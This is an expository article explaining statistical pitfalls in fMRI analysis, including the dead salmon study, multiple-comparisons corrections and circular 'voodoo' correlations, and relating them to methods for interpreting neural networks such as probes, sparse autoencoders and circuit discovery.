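# Methodological critiques of brain imaging and their lessons for interpreting neural networks

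## How brain maps and explanations of neural networks are made

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity from outside the skull by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Researchers have used it since the early 1990s to find out which parts of the brain respond when a person reads a word or looks at a face. Interpretability researchers similarly examine the numbers inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, to explain what the networks do with their inputs. Between 2009 and 2016, three critiques showed that common ways of analysing fMRI data could produce false findings or greatly exaggerate effects. The best known of them reported apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Some interpretability researchers now think their own methods are vulnerable to similar errors, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes that argument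 at length.

### From scan to coloured map

An fMRI scanner detects nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, becomes weakly magnetic when it releases its oxygen, and this weakens the signal from the tissue around it. When part of the brain becomes active, the vessels deliver more oxygen than the cells consume. The fresh blood washes out the deoxygenated haemoglobin, and the signal rises. Researchers call this the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It is faint and slow. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the rise at 0.6–0.8% of the baseline brightness, with a peak four to six seconds after the neurons respond.

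The scanner records this signal in a grid of small boxes called voxels. Lindquist (2008), in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, gives a typical grid of 64 × 64 × 30, or 122,880 voxels, each roughly 3 × 3 × 5 mm. The scanner takes about two seconds to cover the grid and does so between 100 and 2,000 times in a session. The raw data for one person are therefore roughly 100,000 time series, and the studies Lindquist describes usually scanned 10 to 40 people.

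Researchers still dispute how well the BOLD signal reflects neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen consumption alongside the BOLD signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a coloured patch on a brain map to mean that the neurons there worked harder. The three critiques do not depend on this finding, because they concern what analysts did with the signal after it was recorded.

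Before researchers test anything, they clean the images with software. The software corrects for the delays between slices, which the scanner records in sequence, realigns the images where the head has moved, and warps each brain onto a standard template so that a given voxel falls in roughly the same structure in everyone. It then smooths the data by replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of that voxel and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, commonly 4–12 mm wide at half its height. Smoothing suppresses noise and blurs leftover differences in anatomy, but it also makes neighbouring voxels resemble one another, so even pure noise forms blobs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) lists about forty software tools for these and later steps. Three of the general-purpose packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI,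 cover most of the sequence.

Next comes the comparison. Almost any task engages much of the brain, since a person reading words in the scanner is also seeing a screen and perhaps pressing a button. Researchers therefore look at a contrast between two tasks. In an example from Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, the person switches back and forth between reading words (task A) and looking at patterns that contain no language (task B). For each voxel the software then fits a regression:

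*y* = *Xβ* + *ε*

Here *y* is the voxel's signal over time. Each column of *X* is the signal predicted for one task, which the software computes by combining the task's on-off schedule with the delayed shape of the blood response. The weights *β* give the strength of each predicted signal in the actual signal, and *ε* is noise. The contrast is the weight for A minus the weight for B. A t-test divides this difference by its uncertainty to check whether it is distinguishable from zero.

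The software repeats this test at every voxel, fitting each voxel's model independently of its neighbours. Lindquist found it somewhat surprising that the field had settled on this shortcut, given that activity plainly spreads across adjoining voxels. *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026) still describes the voxel-by-voxel linear model as the dominant framework of classical fMRI analysis.

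A group analysis has two levels. The first estimates the contrast at each voxel in each person. The second tests, at each voxel, whether the average of those estimates across people differs from zero. This gives a test statistic for each voxel. To turn these statistics into a picture, the analyst chooses a threshold, colours the voxels that exceed it, leaves the others blank and lays the result over an anatomical scan.

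It is easy to mistake a blank voxel, where the evidence fell short of the threshold, for one where nothing happened. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Go Figure* from a task in which people respond to a central symbol and ignore the ones beside it. With the usual threshold, a slice of the group map showed one active region, on the right side of the brain. When they faded the weaker results instead of deleting them, the slice showed a much more symmetrical response, though still larger on the right.

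### The statistical terms

Suppose ten people do the reading task, and at one voxel nine of them show a higher signal for words than for patterns. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the effect being tested for is absent. Here, that means the voxel responds equally to both tasks, so each person is equally likely to show a higher signal for words or for patterns. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. There are 1,024 equally likely combinations of results for ten people, and in 11 of them nine or ten people show a higher signal for words, so p = 11/1,024, or about 0.011. By convention, many fields call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

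A test with a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. That may be tolerable for a single test. In 20 independent tests with no real effects, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. The chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the familywise error rate. With 100,000 voxels, the same threshold would produce about 5,000 false positives on average if there were no real effects.

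The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the familywise error rate is just under 5%. This is stricter than necessary for smoothed brain data, because neighbouring voxels resemble each other and 100,000 of them amount to far fewer than 100,000 independent tests. Random field theory, the most popular familywise method in fMRI at the time of Lindquist's review, uses the smoothness of the image to estimate the effective number of independent tests.

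The false discovery rate, a more lenient standard, is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If a procedure holds this rate at 5% and typically colours 1,000 voxels, about 50 of them will be false on average. The usual procedure, which the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit. Take five p-values: 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. The limits for a 5% rate are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last to fall under its limit, so the first three count as discoveries, whereas Bonferroni would keep only the first. When there is no real effect anywhere, the two error rates are equal because every discovery is false.

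A permutation test builds its null distribution by reshuffling the data, whereas a t-test relies on a formula for how noise behaves. For example, a study might have one brain measurement from each of three anxious and three calm people. If anxiety is unrelated to the measurement, the labels are arbitrary. There are 20 ways to label three of the six people "anxious", and the analyst computes the difference between the groups for each. If the true labelling gives the largest difference in the expected direction, p = 1/20 = 0.05.

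Reshuffling can also control the familywise error rate for a whole brain. The analyst records the highest test statistic in the image on each reshuffle, and a voxel in the real data counts as significant only if its statistic exceeds 95% of those maxima. Lindquist reports that such methods can improve considerably on random field theory, particularly in small samples.

### What researchers read inside a neural network

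A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Activations play roughly the same role in interpretability as the BOLD signal does in fMRI. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use to test their methods, has 12 layers, and each layer represents every word or piece of a word with 768 numbers. The model also has 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

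*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method broadly, as any process that describes a system's computations in terms humans can understand. Most of the claims now disputed come from five tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Researchers might take a few hundred sentences from film reviews, label each as favourable or unfavourable, and record one layer's activations for each sentence. They then fit the classifier, often just a weighted sum, to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on sentences they held back. If it does well, they may write that "layer 8 encodes sentiment". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that the probe's accuracy shows a correlation, and the network may never use the property.

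A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affected the output. For a photograph that the network has labelled "fish", software computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the "fish" score, and shades the pixels accordingly. A researcher might conclude from the map that the network recognised the fish by the fingers of the angler holding it, a shortcut that Sharkey and colleagues say image models do take. Many of these maps are calculated from slopes, which describe the effect of very small changes and are sometimes a poor approximation for larger ones.

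Sparse autoencoders are used because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network meant to separate these concepts. Its first layer converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them kept at zero by a training rule, and its second layer is trained to rebuild the original activations from that list.

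Researchers call the entries of the list features. To find out what a feature stands for, they look at the texts that activate it most and write a label, or have a language model write one. Sharkey and colleagues cite a feature that tracked whether sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than the test set's official labels. They also report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A list of features therefore describes an approximation of the network, and whatever the reconstruction leaves out is unlabeled.

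In ablation, the researcher switches off a component of the network, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and sees what changes. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a neuron in an image classifier detects dogs, the network should get worse at recognising dogs without it. If it does get worse, that is some causal evidence that the neuron detects dogs.

A related method, activation patching, replaces a component's activation instead of removing it. For example, a researcher runs the prompt "the capital of France is" but gives one component the activation it had for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries some of the information that differs between the prompts. The test cannot detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

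Circuit discovery combines many such interventions to find a subset of components that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers pick a task, treat the network as a graph of connected components, and patch or ablate components to find which ones matter to the task. They then run further experiments to work out what each one does, and check how well the subset accounts for the whole network's behaviour.

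In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Their explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the two best-known classes: "name-mover" heads are responsible for the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one. Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on how closely it matched the full network, whether it left anything out, and whether it included anything unnecessary. The scores supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

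Some claims are much more ambitious than others. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a progression in the questions researchers ask. They first asked whether a network encodes some property, which a probe can answer. They then asked whether a component causes a behaviour, which requires patching, and later what algorithm leads from the input to the behaviour, which they study by analysing circuits.

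Despite that variety, the search often resembles the one in fMRI. A brain-imaging analyst searches about 100,000 voxels for those whose signal varies with a label, such as words versus patterns. Similarly, an interpretability researcher looks through thousands of units, heads or features for those that vary with a label such as "favourable" or "dog". Both then present the ones they find as a picture or a short account, such as a coloured patch of cortex or a diagram of heads that pass a name along. It is a separate question whether the two searches are similar enough for lessons from one field to apply to the other.

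*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the resemblance with a grid. Each cell pairs one layer of the language model BERT with one principal component (a main direction in which that layer's activations vary). A cell is coloured if that component's correlation with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences reaches p < 0.05, with no correction for the number of cells. Several cells are coloured, although this copy of BERT had random weights and so had learned nothing about film reviews.

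## Testing thousands of places at once: the dead salmon

The grid from the untrained copy of BERT has coloured cells because some of its many tests came out positive by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem, and it is much larger in brain scans. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a scan of a dead fish.

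### The arithmetic for a whole brain

According to Soares and colleagues, early fMRI studies usually used a threshold of 0.001 at each voxel, with no correction for the number of voxels. This threshold is fifty times stricter than 0.05, but it still produces many false positives when applied to a whole brain. If no voxel responded to the task, the expected number of false positives would be the number of voxels tested multiplied by the threshold. Bennett and colleagues put a typical fMRI volume at 130,000 voxels, about 60,000 of them in the brain. A threshold of 0.001 would therefore give about 60 false positives in the brain, or 130 in the whole volume. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting no false positives in the brain would be 0.999^60,000, or about 1 in 10^26.

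The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.00000083 for 60,000 voxels and 0.00000038 for 130,000. This works however the voxels are related, because the chance of at least one false positive can never exceed the expected number of false positives, which for 60,000 voxels is 60,000 × (0.05/60,000) = 0.05.

Dividing the threshold by the number of voxels is too strict when neighbouring voxels resemble each other. As an extreme example, if the voxels in each block of ten were identical, the 60,000 voxels would amount to 6,000 separate tests, and a threshold of 0.05/6,000 would be enough to hold the familywise error rate at 5%. Dividing by 60,000 would lower that rate to about 0.5%, but the analyst would miss real effects.

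For *V* voxels and a tolerated false discovery rate *q*, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the *k*-th smallest p-value, *p*(*k*), with the limit *kq*/*V*. It then declares every voxel active up to the last one that meets its limit. The condition can be rearranged as *V* × *p*(*k*)/*k* ≤ *q*. Here *V* × *p*(*k*) is the number of voxels that would have p-values this low by chance if there were no effects at all, and *k* is the number that did, so the fraction roughly estimates the share of false positives. Suppose 3,000 of 60,000 voxels have p-values of 0.001 or less. Chance would account for about 60 of them, or 2%, so all 3,000 pass at a 5% rate. If only 90 voxels had p-values that low, chance could account for two-thirds of them, and a cut-off of 0.001 would be far too loose. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, which is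 usually a reasonable assumption for smoothed images.

Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, compared testing with and without correction on an artificial image of 100 × 100 pixels, with a 50 × 50 square of signal in the middle of random noise. Testing each pixel at 0.05 without correction found 80% of the signal, but would be expected to produce about 375 false positives among the 7,500 empty pixels. Bonferroni correction produced no false positives but found only 16% of the signal. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% found 54%, and 4.9% of the discoveries were false.

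### The fish

Bennett bought the salmon at a market in 2005 and scanned it about an hour later, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. The team was developing scanning protocols at Dartmouth College and wanted an object with several distinct types of tissue. They had already tried a pumpkin and a Cornish game hen, as Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* recounts. The scan went unused until 2008, when Bennett needed an example for a presentation on false positives.

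The salmon was about 18 inches long, weighed 3.8 pounds and, as Bennett and colleagues put it, "was not alive at the time of scanning." They showed it photographs of people in social situations, some of them socially inclusive and others exclusive, and asked it to judge what emotion the person in each photo was feeling. They later gave human volunteers the same task. There were 12 blocks of photographs. Each block had four photos, shown for 2.5 seconds each, followed by 12 seconds of rest. (The design is slightly uncertain. The team's 2009 conference poster describes 15 photos shown for ten seconds each, and 15 blocks would fit the reported scan time of 5.8 minutes better than 12.)

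They processed the images much as they would a person's. The software realigned them, smoothed them with an 8 mm filter and fitted the usual regression at each voxel. They didn't warp the brain onto a standard template, because none exists for salmon. They compared the periods when photographs were shown with rest, and counted a voxel as active if its uncorrected p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels.

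An 81 mm³ cluster of active voxels appeared inside the salmon's brain cavity, and a smaller one appeared in the spinal column. The poster gives the total as 16 significant voxels out of 8,064, when about eight would be expected by chance. That excess is not alarming, because false positives in smoothed data occur in clumps, so their number varies a lot from one scan to the next. The team also made no adjustment for the similarity between successive images, which can make p-values too small.

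They then repeated the test with two corrections, one controlling the false discovery rate at 5% and the other using random field theory to hold the familywise error rate at 5%. Neither left any active voxels, even when the team relaxed the rates to 25%. The poster's figures help explain why the false discovery rate correction found nothing. If chance would produce eight voxels and the scan produced 16, the estimated share of false positives at that cut-off is about half, well above 25%. The empty result at 25% is not especially surprising, because every discovery in a dead fish is false, so a correction set to 25% should leave about three in four such scans with no active voxels.

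The original data no longer exist, so Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead salmon while showing it a flashing checkerboard. They again found clusters before correction and none after. One cluster would have survived if it had been slightly larger, a reminder that correction makes false positives rare but does not eliminate them. When they also displayed the weaker results, the whole map looked noisy and had no relation to the fish's anatomy.

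Murphy, in *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, pointed out in 2009 that the salmon study used "just one fish", with no comparison between groups. Bennett, Wolford and Miller accept that the scan bears only on the analysis of a single subject. Most human studies combine many people, and a chance blob in one brain is unlikely to recur in the same place in the others. But the group analysis also runs a test at every voxel. With 60,000 group tests and no real effects, a threshold of 0.001 still produces about 60 false positives on average. The argument for correcting group studies therefore rests on this arithmetic, which the salmon illustrates.

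### How many researchers corrected

To see how common this mistake was, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI papers published in 2008 corrected for multiple comparisons. Across five journals, 347 of 490 papers did, or 71%. The rate ranged from 60% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* to 75% in *Human Brain Mapping*, with *NeuroImage* at 74% (193 of 260). It was much lower in one conference poster session, where 9 of 42 presentations made the correction, or 21%.

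Later surveys found very different rates. Yeung's *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018) examined 388 papers from 2017. It also summarised three earlier counts: one by Carp, one by Woo and colleagues, and one by Guo, Parlar and colleagues in *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* (2014).

| Survey | Papers examined | Share without correction |
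|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | 490 from five journals, 2008 | 29% |
| Carp | 241 from 2007–2012 | 41% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 clinical studies, 2010–2011 | 19% |
| Woo and colleagues | 814 from seven leading journals, 2010–2011 | 6% |
| Yeung | 388 from 125 journals, 2017 | 4% |

Carp and Woo's group covered overlapping years but got 41% and 6%, so much of the difference must come from which papers they chose and how they classified them. The table therefore can't be read as a steady decline. Yeung's figure also somewhat understates the use of uncorrected results, because where a paper used several thresholds he recorded the strictest one in its main analyses. Still, uncorrected results seem to have become less common since 2008. The salmon study may have contributed, as Scientific American's blogger suggested, but nobody has shown this, and journals were also tightening their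 rules. By 2016 *NeuroImage: Clinical* was refusing papers that drew conclusions from uncorrected p-values.

Some subfields look much worse than these averages. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of how language processing reorganises after a stroke, covers 204 voxel-by-voxel analyses. Only 18% handled multiple comparisons satisfactorily or with minor limitations. About 60% either lacked a principled correction or never made the direct statistical comparison they needed. The rest used corrections that statisticians now know to be too lenient, as did many other brain imaging studies that report corrected results.

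### The case for leaving results uncorrected

Many researchers who skipped correction feared losing real effects, which are often weak in fMRI. Instead, they combined a p-value threshold of 0.001 to 0.005 for each voxel with a minimum cluster size, typically 6 to 20 voxels, reasoning that false positives tend to form small clusters.

A minimum cluster size removes many false positives, but the right minimum depends on the data. Bennett, Wolford and Miller mention two studies whose researchers calculated it properly, using the same software. One needed clusters of at least 10 voxels to keep the familywise error rate at 5%, and the other needed 81. Bennett and his colleagues also trace a popular justification for the 10-voxel rule to a 1995 paper that examined flat slices, where clusters behave differently from those in a three-dimensional volume.

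Lieberman and Cunningham defended the looser approach in 2009. They recommended a threshold of 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels, which their simulations suggested was a fair balance between false positives and missed effects. They argued that false positives do limited damage because later studies will fail to replicate them and meta-analyses will filter them out, but that meta-analyses can't include missed effects that were never published.

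Bennett, Wolford and Miller thought false positives did more lasting harm than missed effects. A later study can find a missed effect, but a published false positive is hard to correct because journals rarely print null results. As a graduate student, Miller looked for differences in brain activity between true and false memories, and never published his results because none survived correction. Another group had used a loose threshold on the same question, found different regions and published in a major journal. Nearly all later studies on the topic also used uncorrected thresholds, and their results proved difficult to replicate.

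In practice, self-correction depends on people running replications and journals publishing the failures, so Bennett, Wolford and Miller have the stronger argument. Their demand was also quite modest, since they accepted a false discovery rate of 10% or more, or an uncorrected map, as long as readers also learned the error rate for the whole brain. Readers can't learn that rate from a threshold of 0.005 and ten voxels. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which this combination produced significant clusters in pure noise almost every time.

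The looser approach has lasted anyway. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) found 152 papers from 2019–2022 that cited the article to justify a threshold. Of these, 108 combined an uncorrected voxel threshold with a minimum cluster size, though a few calculated that size for their own data. Only 30 used a threshold that Lieberman and Cunningham had recommended, and none of the 108 also matched the voxel size and smoothing in the original simulations.

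### How the story changed in the retelling

The salmon study was hard to publish. Bennett told Live Science that most reviewers for the 2009 Human Brain Mapping conference thought the poster was a prank. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the team submitted a paper to the journal *Human Brain Mapping*. The paper eventually appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Serendipitous and Unexpected Results*. In 2012 it won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think.

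By then, the story had become a less accurate account of the experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes "standard analyses of the time" that found brain regions "predictive of social emotions". Calling the analyses standard is partly fair, because Bennett's team called 0.001 a standard threshold and most of the posters they surveyed lacked correction for multiple comparisons. But most published papers did correct, and Bennett told Live Science that the target was "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics".

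The second phrase is wrong because the contrast compared photographs with rest, not one emotion with another. Even in a living person, a cluster from this contrast could have reflected just looking at a screen.

Some bloggers took the result to mean that the fish was still thinking, or had a soul. A more persistent misreading is that the study discredited fMRI as a whole. Taylor and colleagues complain that people outside the field consistently cite it this way, and they partly blame its only figure, which shows the coloured voxels before correction. The corrected result, in which no voxels remained, appears only in the text.

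Both analyses used the same scanner, software and data, and the corrected one gave the right answer. The experiment shows that a map with an uncorrected threshold can contain nothing but false positives. It does not estimate how many published findings are false, and it gives no reason to doubt a result that has survived a sound correction. Uncorrected results are not all false. Bennett, Wolford and Miller describe a reanalysis of 11 brain-imaging studies, eight of which still had significant voxels after familywise correction. The other three had none, though a strict correction may have removed some real effects.

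Bennett and colleagues also distinguished the multiple comparisons problem from the nonindependence error, in which researchers pick voxels for their high correlation and then report that correlation, which exaggerates the size of the effect.

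## Choosing voxels and measuring the effect on the same data: voodoo correlations

Correcting for multiple comparisons helps an analyst decide whether an effect exists, but it does not show how large the effect is. Suppose 1,000 voxels all have a true correlation of 0.3 with people's anxiety scores, and noise scatters the measured correlations between about −0.1 and 0.7. An analyst who keeps only the voxels above 0.6 has made no false discoveries, because every one of them has a real correlation with anxiety. But their average will be above 0.6, more than double the true value. (A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.)

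Choosing voxels and measuring the effect on the same data is the nonindependence error, also called circular analysis or double dipping. The selection favours voxels where noise happened to exaggerate the effect, so an effect measured on those data includes that noise.

The best-known critique of this error began with a talk. Edward Vul, then a graduate student, told Lehrer in *Voodoo Correlations* that he and Hal Pashler had heard a speaker report a very high correlation between activity in one brain area and how fast people walked out of the room at the end of the study, about two hours after the scan. They found this hard to believe, but only later worked out how such a number could arise. Vul and colleagues first circulated their paper as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", then published it in 2009 under a milder title.

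### Correlations that looked too high

The paper's examples come from research on emotion, personality and social behaviour. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned 13 people during a game designed to make them feel rejected, and later asked how distressed they had felt. Distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain's midline. Another group reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and one region's response to angry speech. Taken literally, this correlation means that the region's response accounted for 92% of the variation between people in proneness to anxiety.

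Vul and colleagues thought such numbers were too high for the instruments. The reliability of a measure is how well it agrees with itself when researchers repeat it on the same people. Random noise adds to the spread of each measure but not to the variation they share, so it lowers the correlation between them:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

For personality questionnaires, Vul and colleagues considered a reliability of 0.7 to 0.8 somewhat optimistic. There was less evidence for fMRI, and it varied more. A finger-tapping study found reliabilities between 0 and 0.76, and a memory study averaged 0.60. They used 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the expected measured correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they give it as 0.74). A perfect correlation is far-fetched, because it would require activity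 in a single region, during a single task, to reflect everything about a trait.

To see how often researchers exceeded this figure, Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait, many of them above 0.74. The articles rarely explained voxel selection in enough detail, so Vul and colleagues emailed the research teams, and 53 of the 55 replied. Twenty-eight teams had correlated the trait with activity at each voxel, picked out the voxels that passed a threshold, and used the same data to report either an average over those voxels or the value at the single highest one.

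These analyses produced most of the suspiciously high correlations. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, traced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 to such analyses, even after adding 35 correlations that their critics wanted included.

### How noise becomes a strong correlation

In the most extreme case, the error can produce a strong correlation from random data. Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments with 10 people each, giving every person random values for 10,000 voxels and a personality score. In each experiment, they kept the voxels that correlated positively with the score at p < 0.01, then measured the correlation between the score and the average activity of those voxels.

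The result is easy to work out by hand. About 1% of the voxels pass by chance, which is 100 of the 10,000. With 10 people, a voxel needs a t-statistic of about 2.90 to reach a one-tailed p-value of 0.01. The corresponding correlation is

*r* = *t*/√(*t*² + 8) = 2.90/√(8.41 + 8) ≈ 0.715

where 8 is the number of people minus two. Every voxel that passes therefore has a correlation above roughly 0.71, and the average is about 0.78. Averaging the voxels' activity makes matters worse. All they have in common is a chance resemblance to the personality score, so the rest of their noise largely cancels out, and the combined signal correlates almost perfectly with the score. Less would cancel in a real scan, because neighbouring voxels share some of their noise.

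Researchers often published a scatterplot to show that a few unusual people weren't responsible for their correlation. But a scatterplot of the selected voxels looks convincing even when the data are pure noise, because the selection removed the voxels with weak correlations.

Vul and colleagues also made the error deliberately with stock prices. They correlated temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with each of 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days. They then averaged the correlations that passed a high threshold and got −0.87. With thousands of stocks and only ten days, some were bound to correlate strongly with the temperature by chance, and there was no reason to expect those correlations to last.

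The error can also create a false difference between groups. A study of jealousy reported that activity in the insula correlated at 0.88 with jealousy about emotional infidelity in men but at −0.03 in women. In another region, the correlations were 0.88 for women and −0.07 for men. The researchers had chosen the first region for its high correlation in men and the second for its high correlation in women, so the selection inflated the correlation only in the group used to choose each region. Random data could have produced the same pattern, so these results are not strong evidence that men's and women's brains handle jealousy differently.

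Most real studies fall between pure noise and a perfectly measured effect. Suppose a test has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power). Then only the highest 40% of possible measurements pass the threshold. If the measurements follow a bell curve, those that pass overestimate the effect by nearly one standard error on average. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but exaggerates the effect more, because only higher measurements pass. Vul and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation that required groups of adjacent voxels to pass together. Correcting for multiple comparisons can therefore make the nonindependence error worse.

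### A misread table

Vul and colleagues also questioned whether some of the effects existed at all. Several papers had combined the ten-voxel rule with a threshold of 0.005, and cited Forman and colleagues' 1995 paper on flat slices as justification. The rejection study said that this combination kept the chance of a false positive at each voxel below 0.000001.

That figure seems to come from a table in which Forman and colleagues assumed a slice of 128 × 128 voxels and smoothing only 0.6 voxels wide. The rejection study searched a volume of 19 × 64 × 64 voxels and smoothed it by more than two voxel widths, which makes false clusters larger.

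Vul and colleagues simulated noise with the rejection study's settings and found a false cluster in nearly every run. Holding the familywise error rate at 5% would have required clusters of at least 41 voxels. Even if the brain had filled only a tenth of the scanned volume, an assumption generous to the study, noise would have produced a false cluster 60% of the time, and the minimum cluster size would have been 27 voxels.

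The mistake was serious for the papers that made it. If a correlation is inflated by selection, the only sound evidence for an effect is that the voxels passed a proper threshold, and here they hadn't. But in their reply Vul and colleagues stressed that most of the studies they surveyed did not misread the table. (Later research found a different problem, in which cluster corrections failed even when researchers used the software as intended.)

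### Ways to avoid the error

An analyst can avoid the error by choosing the voxels without looking at the trait. In the rejection study, for example, the researchers could have found the voxels within each person's anterior cingulate that were more active during exclusion than inclusion. They could then have averaged the activity in those voxels into one number per person and run a single correlation between that number and distress. This method also allows the region's exact position to differ between people. However, it could miss voxels whose response varies with distress but averages out to zero across the group.

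Vul and colleagues also recommended splitting the data. If each person had four scanning runs with exclusion and four without, the analyst could use two of each to find the voxels with the highest correlations, then use the remaining runs to measure the correlation in those voxels. In the remaining runs, noise is as likely to lower a selected voxel's correlation as to raise it. Every person still contributes to the final correlation, though each person's brain measurement is noisier by a factof about √2. The analyst also needs only one test in the second half, so it doesn't require a strict correction.

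When Vul and colleagues wrote their reply, they knew of only one reanalysis of this kind. Poldrack and Mumford had split a dataset by runs, and the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56. Vul and colleagues say this shows that *r* was overestimated by at least a factor of two, but the factor of two applies to the share of variation explained, which fell from 66% to 31%.

They acknowledged in the same reply that splitting by runs protects against measurement noise but still draws both halves from the same people. If the most anxious people in a small sample happen to have an unusually strong response in some voxel, the correlation will appear in both halves and may still be absent in the wider population. To rule that out, the analyst must choose the voxels in one group of people and measure the correlation in another.

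Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, proposed a model that adjusts the estimates themselves. It treats the true correlations across the brain as a population, most of them small, and shrinks each measured correlation towards the population average, with noisier measurements shrunk more. In a simplified version, suppose the true correlations are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3. The model would multiply each measurement by 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.3²), or 0.2, so a measured correlation of 0.8 would shrink to 0.16. Lindquist and Gelman acknowledge that a realistic version is hard to build because the voxels and their errors are not independent of each other.

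### The defence of whole-brain searches

Matthew Lieberman, who had co-authored the rejection study, replied with Berkman and Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that Vul and colleagues had misdescribed the method. They argued that researchers doing a whole-brain search make inferences in a single valid step, by testing the correlation at every voxel and identifying the regions where it is reliable. In their view, the published *r* values and scatterplots merely describe what the search found.

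Lieberman explained this to Lehrer, in *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, by building on an example from Vul. If researchers want to know whether psychology is harder than sociology, it would be absurd to pick only students who did better in psychology and then compare their grades in the two subjects. But Lieberman said brain researchers were asking something closer to "at which colleges are psychology grades higher?", and that it is perfectly reasonable to look for those colleges and describe them.

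This defence is right about where effects exist. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) makes the same point about the noise simulation and the stock prices. A study that controls its familywise error rate is unlikely to contain any false positives, so pure noise is a poor model of its results. Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search is sound, and conceded that their simulations might have led readers to think the whole literature was noise.

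But the defence doesn't make the reported correlations accurate. A search may correctly identify colleges where psychology grades are higher, but the gap measured at those colleges that year will still tend to overstate the lasting gap. Lindquist and Gelman wrote that even with proper correction "the reported correlation will be radically inflated." They had reason to be sympathetic to the defence, since Lindquist collaborated with Wager. Lieberman told Lehrer that there was probably some inflation, and that the field had long known about it.

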